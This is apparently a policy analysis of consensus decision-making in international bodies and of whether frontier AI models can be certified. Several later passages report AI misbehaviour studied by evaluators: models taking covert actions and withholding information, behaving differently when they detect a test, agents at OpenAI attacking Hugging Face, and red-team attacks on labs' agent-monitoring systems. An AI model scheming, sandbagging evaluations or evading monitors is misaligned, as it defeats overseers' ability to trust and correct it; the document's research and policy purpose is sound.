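Weaker states have sometimes used the veto effectively. At a ministerial meeting in Montreal in December 1988, talks between the United States and Europe on agriculture broke down, and Argentina proposed to block agreement in every other area until farm trade was settled. According to SUNS (1988), Argentina had been warning of this for some time, but the major traders and the GATT secretariat had not taken the warnings seriously. Four other Latin American countries joined Argentina, and ministers had to put the results on hold until the following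 April. The five exporters were harder to isolate than one would have been, because they acted together and many other countries shared their grievance.

*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) concluded that consensus favours the status quo and that some members are better able to sustain a veto than others. It recommended a visible "shadow of a vote", in which members would still seek consensus but know that a vote could follow. The founding agreement of China's WAICO includes this kind of fallback. In talks on frontier AI, the United States and China could hold out longest against a text they disliked and do most to make others accept one they liked.

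### Good compliance with shallow rules

States may all comply with a text they all accept, but this may be because it asks little of them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

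Governments similarly choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each is tempted to cheat by keeping its own tariffs high. The temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cut gets deeper. A 5% cut holds if the victim punishes cheating by raising its own tariffs again for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but deeper treaties need heavier penalties whenever states can gain by cheating.

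Past arms treaties offer suggestive evidence. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, so neither side had to give up much. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. It capped certain American aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but they were built at closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20% larger than announced.

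When governments deepened trade rules in the Uruguay Round, they also strengthened enforcement by reversing the consensus rule. Under GATT, the losing side could veto a ruling against it. In the WTO, members adopt a panel's report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it.

Downs and colleagues admit that some deep treaties had little enforcement, such as START, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. They suspect the political changes in the Soviet Union would have brought large cuts even without the treaty. They concede that strongly enforced treaties are too rare for a proper comparison, so their argument is stronger as a criticism of compliance statistics than as proof that penalties work.

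Governments would learn little from perfect compliance with a universal frontier AI standard unless they also asked which laboratories had acted differently because of it. A duty to keep an incident plan, for example, would probably change little at a company that already had one.

### Abandoning the text, or taking it elsewhere

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators drafted a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft and abandoned what Ryan calls a decade of work. American officials argued that the inspections would not reliably catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies.

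The other governments could have adopted the protocol among themselves, but they abandoned it because few of them saw much use in inspections that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry. The parties set up a new working group on compliance and verification only in 2022. Two years later the General Assembly agreed without a vote to a resolution on strengthening the convention, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The convention still had no inspectors. AI laboratories have the same worry about secrets, so this case is still relevant to them despite its age.

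When three states blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters responded differently, by taking it to a vote in the UN General Assembly. The treaty sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, and the United States had made consensus a condition of taking part in the negotiations. A first conference failed in July 2012 when the United States asked for more time. A second ended on 28 March 2013 with Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking the text. The General Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it entered into force in December 2014.

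The vote allowed the Assembly to adopt the treaty despite three objectors whose participation was not essential, but it could not bring in the largest exporters. The United States signed but never ratified, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. Russia did not sign. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. The adopted text also kept all the compromises that diplomats had made to satisfy everybody. In terms of the example, states had negotiated under a ceiling of 4 and then used a voting rule that would have allowed 8.

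A third response is for like-minded states to each adopt the blocked rule in their own law. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on a list of weapons and sensitive technologies, and each member then controls their export under national law. After Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its objections stopped most significant additions, though members still agreed on some minor changes.

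Several members then acted in parallel. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada introduced nearly identical controls on quantum computers, including the same threshold of 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum items and advanced chipmaking equipment, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. In 2025 the European Union put similar items on its common list.

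This worked because the members already had export control laws and officials to apply them. The relevant goods are made by a few countries, most of them friendly. Russia could block a common list, but it could not stop the Netherlands from adopting its own regulation. A pathogen test for AI models would be harder to introduce this way, because few governments have a law requiring such tests or staff who can carry them out. Chip controls to back up the test would be much easier to introduce.

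### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, are the closest test so far of consensus on AI itself. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Consensus lets an objector cause delays long before anyone discusses a treaty. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so delegates held the whole meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

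Supporters of a treaty have gone to the General Assembly to show their numbers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed a resolution on the weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. With that majority, supporters could have opened treaty negotiations, but they settled for consultations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed going further. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, a year later. Russia had complained in 2023 that taking the subject to the Assembly undermined the convention's own expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

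The expert group eventually adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The report included a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, based on the group's work, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

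The decision fell to a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

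Experts now have two years to write the instrument, again by consensus, and to recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement that kept a treaty possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the delegates avoided deadlock by agreeing on almost nothing, though the September text gives them more to build on than they had three years ago.

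Article 8 of the convention offers one way around the objectors. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, a conference open to all states must follow. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 parties that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is only one more than needed, and some of the 66 might not want to call a conference against the wishes of the United States and Russia. Opponents could also insist on consensus once the conference met, because Article 8 says states must adopt new protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

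Supporters could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. That treaty is much stricter than consensus would have allowed, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three would not cover some of the armies most likely to use them.

### Shipping emissions and a majority that could not vote

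Majority voting would not necessarily have solved these problems. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) can adopt rules for ships by vote, though it prefers consensus. In April 2025, 63 states supported its Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard and charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. When delegates met in October for final adoption, few people expected trouble, according to WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026).

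Before the meeting, the United States threatened countries that supported the fee with tariffs, port taxes, sanctions and visa restrictions. On 17 October delegates voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. Adoption would have needed two-thirds of the states voting, and the 49 against adjourning made up only 46%, although some of those that voted for delay may have supported the framework itself. Even if the framework had been adopted, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, was among the opponents.

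Suppose that, in the bargaining example, the most reluctant of the five states is powerful and threatens to take 3 points from any state that votes for a standard stricter than 4. The state that prefers 4 would gain only 3 points from a standard of 5 and less from anything stricter, so it now refuses to go above 5. The ceiling under a four-fifths vote falls from 8 to 5. A threat to take 4 points would lower the ceiling to 4, the same as if the reluctant state had a formal veto.

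In May 2026 IMO members kept the Net-Zero Framework as the basis for their talks but agreed to consider alternatives. At the same session, the committee adopted a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, with a limit of 0.10% on sulphur in fuel (inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026)). So the dispute over carbon had not stopped the organisation's ordinary work. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that by September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central pricing system.

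On 4 December 2026, however, delegates postponed the decision again, to 2027. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, warned that the island state might turn to other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. The European Union has a regional rule to fall back on because it already charges large ships that call at its ports for their emissions. However, its earlier attempt to charge foreign airlines met fierce resistance.

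The shipping case suggests that a better voting rule in an AI body's charter may not solve deadlock, because a government with enough trade leverage can discourage others from using the rule. American pressure on supporters of a strict AI standard could be even stronger, since many of them depend on American chips and models.

### Agreement through softer duties

Negotiators can also keep a reluctant government in an agreement by requiring less of it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, did this with its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, which negotiated as an observer state, did not want treaty duties to apply directly to private companies. The final text lets each government either apply the convention's principles to companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".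 It also exempts activities that protect national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, welcomed it as the first binding treaty of its kind and a rare formal agreement on AI between the United States and the EU. But she noted that it could be seen as a set of minimum standards with few obligations, and that it lacked a robust system for reporting and enforcing compliance. She also warned that the American election that November might lead some signatories to change course.

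The softened duty matters a great deal for frontier AI because all of the leading American laboratories are private companies. In the pathogen example, the home state could leave its laboratory to a voluntary code and call this an appropriate measure. The objecting state would then have no clear breach of the treaty to complain about, though it would gain a forum in which to raise the question and perhaps a text to tighten later.

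### Where consensus has worked

The cases above cannot show how often consensus fails, because they are not a random sample and failed talks attract more attention than routine agreements. Several consensus agreements have been both binding and useful. In 1995 the parties to the convention that now deals with autonomous weapons banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Antena 3 reports that the convention's parties have produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but in 2003 they agreed on binding duties to clear unexploded munitions.

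After some twenty years of talks, WTO members agreed in 2022 to stop subsidising illegal fishing and the fishing of overexploited stocks. They reached agreement by postponing the hardest question, how to limit the subsidies that encourage overfishing in general. The agreement entered into force in 2025.

In each of these successes, conditions made agreement easier. Few governments had invested much in blinding lasers, so they gave up little by banning them. The Uruguay Round was large enough for most countries to find something they wanted in it, and the biggest traders made sure that countries would lose by staying out. On fisheries, members adopted only the part they could agree on. The ban on blinding lasers is perhaps the most encouraging precedent for AI, because it shows that rivals can give up a weapon by consensus if they act before they depend on it. Frontier models are already valuable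 to the companies and governments that have them, so it is too late to do this for the technology as a whole, though it may not be for particular uses.

Chairs have also occasionally overridden a lone objector, though this would probably not work against the United States or China. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia opposed the final text, but the conference's Mexican president declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto.

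### Ways out for frontier AI

Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks the United States and China both have strong reasons to object to a treaty. The United States has most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Consensus talks at the UN would therefore tend towards weak standards that every state could accept. Chatham House thinks serious governance may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction becomes visibly worse than cooperation.

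That prediction is plausible, but relying on it would be a poor plan because governments negotiating after a disaster would have little time to work out what to test. It also applies mainly to enforceable limits. China, for example, could accept a shared definition of a serious incident while still objecting to outside inspectors, and that definition would be useful after a crisis.

Suppose the objecting state proposes a pathogen test in a UN forum and the home state blocks it. If the home state is a middling power, an attractive option would be to follow the route of the Arms Trade Treaty. The other governments could adopt the test by vote within days, which would put pressure on the home state to follow. If the home state is the United States or China, a vote would mostly record the disagreement. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human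 control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

Against a home state of that size, the objecting state would probably do better to combine two of the other routes. It could accept a softer universal text that keeps the home state reporting incidents and discussing tests, while adopting the strict test with a few allies, as Wassenaar's members did with quantum computers. The allies would have to be ready for American threats like those at the IMO, and together they would need a large enough market or enough chipmaking equipment for their test to matter.

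## Can frontier AI be certified?

Allies that adopt a strict pathogen test, a universal body that issues certificates, and a single regulator that has to defend a ban in court all need someone to decide whether a particular model has passed. For other governments to trust its finding, a certifier needs something to examine that stays the same for long enough, a threshold for passing, and a test that measures the danger. It also needs access to the model and its developer, enough independence to report bad news, and a rule for withdrawing the certificate.

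### Slow standards and fast releases

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission expected most companies to comply with these rules by following European standards. In 2023 it asked JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) were still trying to have them ready by the end of 2026, and asked the committee to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

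The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into other products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it wanted fixed dates to be the latest start dates, with the rules applying earlier if the standards and guidelines were ready. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The law firm Cooley says the final text was adopted on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the first of the original deadlines.

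Frontier developers work to a much shorter timetable. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, a list of the models that the British evaluator Apollo Research has tested for deception. At that pace, one developer would release eight more models during the EU's 16-month postponement of the rules for stand-alone systems.

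Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, gives two reasons why JTC 21 has been slow. It has to find consensus among an unusually large and varied membership, and the EU has asked it to standardise practices for which no state of the art exists. A smaller committee would solve only the first problem. Published standards can also become outdated, because ISO and IEC typically revise them only every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, although a committee can start a revision sooner.

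The delayed European standards do not cover frontier models as such, so they are only indirect evidence. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice that independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025, without a ballot of national standards bodies. Governments can therefore get rules for frontier AI fairly quickly if they give up consensus among standards bodies. But the experts finished quickly partly because they left the hardest part undecided. The code requires a developer's evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it does not specify a test that every model must take or a score that it must reach.

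### Certifying the organisation

If certifiers cannot keep up with AI models, they can examine the companies that make them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI "management system", meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The company decides which of its activities the system covers, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and the likely effects on people, and chooses controls to reduce them. An annex suggests controls, and the company must explain why it leaves any out. The company then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds.

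An outside auditor samples the records and interviews staff to check that all this happens. Certificates normally last three years, with annual surveillance audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from the auditing firm Schellman, and has released many models since.

The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable. In the pathogen example, the laboratory could assess the danger, record that its managers had accepted it, appoint someone to watch for misuse, and pass the audit. The auditor could object if the laboratory had skipped its own procedure, but not if it had followed the procedure and reached a reckless conclusion. Two laboratories with opposite views of the same danger could both hold the certificate.

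The certificate still makes it much easier for a regulator to find out who approved a release and on what evidence. But a government would be making a serious mistake if it accepted the certificate as proof that the model is safe.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tried a design that requires more from companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as organisations to see whether the AI agents working inside them might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR designed it to be repeated.

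Frontier AI systems are hard to certify because they keep changing. Limiting each finding to a stated period solves much of this problem, just as accountants sign off a company's accounts for one year without promising anything about the next. But a finding about March is weak evidence about a model that appears in April, so assessments would have to be frequent, and METR would need far more staff to assess every developer.

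### Choosing a threshold

Thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training are the easiest to check. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its most advanced category. Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by an international group of experts whose leaders come from Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, defines frontier AI by its capabilities instead of a fixed number. Capabilities are closer to what governments worry about, but a certifier cannot apply this definition until someone has chosen the tests and the pass marks.

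Such tests can quickly become too easy for new models, as Anthropic's experience shows. In its risk report of February 2026, the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the tests of autonomy were "saturated", meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with it in its review of 8 May because of evidence that emerged later.

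The most capable model in the report, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out on 5 February. A certifier deciding before the release would have had neither a working threshold nor the later evidence. It could have refused the certificate and held back a model that METR later judged acceptable on this point. Or it could have approved the model, relying largely on what the company's own staff said.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

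Nine countries and the EU have been working on shared tests since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network's three joint exercises are the best evidence so far on whether different testers would reach the same verdict.

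In the pilot exercise in late 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, tested a model on two software platforms. Members recorded their methods in detail so they could see how differences in method affected the results.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested whether results changed with the language of the test and whether AI graders agreed with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). They gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI graders' reliability also varied.

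The third exercise dealt with agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The joint report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), focuses more on problems of method than on which model did best. AI grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

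An unreliable grader could easily change whether a model is certified. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the standard allows at most 3%. If the grader recognises 95% of the harmful answers in English, the measured rate is 3.8% and the model fails. If it recognises only 60% of them in Telugu, the measured rate is 2.4% and the same model passes. A company could then get its model certified by choosing to be tested where the grader misses more harmful answers.

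The exercises also involved less independent checking than the number of members suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that in all three, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the third. Kenya helped design the third exercise but did not run any models. When members agree on a result, some are therefore accepting another government's calculation. That may be enough for research, but an objecting state would want to repeat a disputed test itself.

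In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It tells them to define what they want to measure, check that the test measures it ("construct validity"), and consider whether the results would hold outside the test ("external validity"). It warns that test questions may have been in a model's training data. It also tells evaluators to work to bring out a model's full ability, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

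The network's first guidance covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. It also does not cover how to interpret the results. To certify that a model would not help an amateur make a pathogen, an evaluator would probably need an uplift study, an attack on the safeguards and an agreed interpretation of the results, so the guidance covers almost none of what the objecting state wants to know.

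The research group Epoch AI found a related problem in the reports that laboratories publish with their models. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can compare these results between laboratories and can usually see sample questions. The other tests are often more realistic, but laboratories disclose too little about them for outsiders to tell, in most cases, what the results mean. An international standard would be easiest to write for the question sets, although answering questions about viruses is quite different from producing a virus.

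Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 requests, the chance that it gives none in a test of 1,000 requests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million requests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of request tested. Attackers keep looking for a wording that works rather than picking requests at random, and they can share it once they find it.

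Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method, developed with Apollo Research, that cut one model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the improvement might partly reflect the model's growing ability to notice when it was being evaluated. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report on the model linked this to how often the model said during Apollo's tests that it was being tested.

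Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when they learned that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to reduce their emissions during official tests. They responded by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use. After OpenAI had to restrict a model that could work alone for long periods, it wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to suspend a model or return to an earlier version. A certificate that depended on continued monitoring would be more credible than one based on a single examination.

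### Access and independence at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators have gained much better access in the past year. In July 2025, OpenAI still had the final say over which outside findings went into its published reports on new models, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

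Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

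OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests detect deception and manipulation. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers.

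| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a second assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No substantive talks with staff outside an approved list unless OpenAI is involved | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
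| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

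Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said conversations with employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap for a certifier, because checking whether a company keeps its promises is one of the more manageable tasks.

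The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe in general terms what was missing.

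A certificate can still work despite this kind of secrecy, because people who rely on one seldom see the evidence behind it. But they have to trust the certifier's judgement, and much of the redacted evidence here had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would find it hard to accept such a report from an American non-profit. An international auditor would probably face the same redactions, since Anthropic's reason for them applies even more strongly to a body with foreign members.

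Evaluators also need the companies' permission to do their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to survive the loss of any one laboratory's goodwill. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and no known law stops them from ending the arrangements. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, which makes it more independent in this respect, though it has far less experience of working inside laboratories.

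Time may limit an investigation as much as secrecy does. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or lacking important details.

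### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft are in most ways easier to certify than AI models. Their designs change slowly, regulators have decades of accident data, and engineers understand how the parts work. Certification still failed for the 737 MAX, because the US regulator relied too heavily on Boeing and other countries relied on its judgment.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, because the company knew the design best and the agency did not have the staff to examine everything. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the horizontal tail 0.6 degrees at a time, but during flight testing it raised the limit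 to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that MCAS had been extended, and agreed that Boeing could leave it out of the pilots' manual.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases a faulty reading had activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

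Other authorities had largely accepted the FAA's approval after limited checks of their own. This is how mutual recognition should work, but it also meant that a mistake in one country's process put passengers in dozens of countries at risk. After the second crash, other governments stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the same day the FAA told other authorities it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March. Canada and then the United States followed on 13 March.

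The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. The EU conducted its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. So for years, regulators abroad relied less on the FAA's certificate.

Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying states has a similar chain of delegation, from the laboratory to the national regulator to the international auditors. If the laboratory changed a model after the assessment without reporting it, as Boeing did with MCAS, the auditors, at the end of the chain, would be the least likely to notice. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring developers to report changes directly to everyone who relies on the certificate and by letting evaluators test the final version.

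The groundings also show the value of letting each member suspend recognition immediately. If a treaty had obliged China and the EU to accept the FAA's certificate until a joint body withdrew it, the aircraft would have kept flying for longer. But a government can abuse this power, for instance to exclude a competitor under the pretext of safety. It would help to require any member that suspends recognition to publish its evidence within, say, 30 days or restore recognition.

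Suspension works less well for AI models that people have already downloaded, because it stops only law-abiding companies from using them. Open-weight models therefore need stricter examination before release than models that a company can switch off.

Governments that want to make their own decisions in an emergency also need their own experts. The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that most had adequate institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. In an AI emergency like the one in March 2019, many of them could do little more than copy whichever government acted first.

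### Claims that a certifier can support now

A certifier can already usefully assess a laboratory's security practices, including who can copy a model's weights, whether the laboratory keeps records of access, and how well its defences withstand an attack. METR has done comparable work on the systems that monitor AI agents inside laboratories. In early 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of these systems at Anthropic, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR. A certificate could record what the attackers tried and whether the company fixed what they found, but it could not guarantee that nobody will ever break in. Certifiers would have to meet similar security requirements because they hold confidential information from the companies they assess.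 METR disclosed in August that thieves had stolen one of its access keys, although the key gave access only to public models.

A certifier can also confirm that a developer carried out particular tests. The certificate would name the version of the model, the questions or tasks, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and the result. To identify the version, the developer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file containing the weights. If the developer later retrains the model, the codes no longer match and the certificate lapses, without any argument about whether the change was important. The certifier would also have to list the tools and instructions the model had during the test, because these can change what it does even if the weights stay the same.

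Incident reporting is somewhat harder to certify. An auditor can check that staff know what to report and compare a sample of the company's internal records with the reports the regulator received. This would catch a company that regularly hides serious incidents but could miss a single unreported incident, especially one that nobody in the company had noticed. Certifying a state's reporting system would be premature in most countries, since fewer than 30% of those in the World Internet Conference's sample have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

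No certifier can yet support the claim that a frontier model is safe. The claim depends on what attackers will discover after release, which tools people will connect to the model, and how it behaves when it detects no sign of a test. Experts can give an opinion on the risk as of a given date, as METR does, and governments should take such opinions seriously. But competent people can disagree about these judgements, and a standard that treated them as measurements would invite the kind of dispute it was meant to settle.

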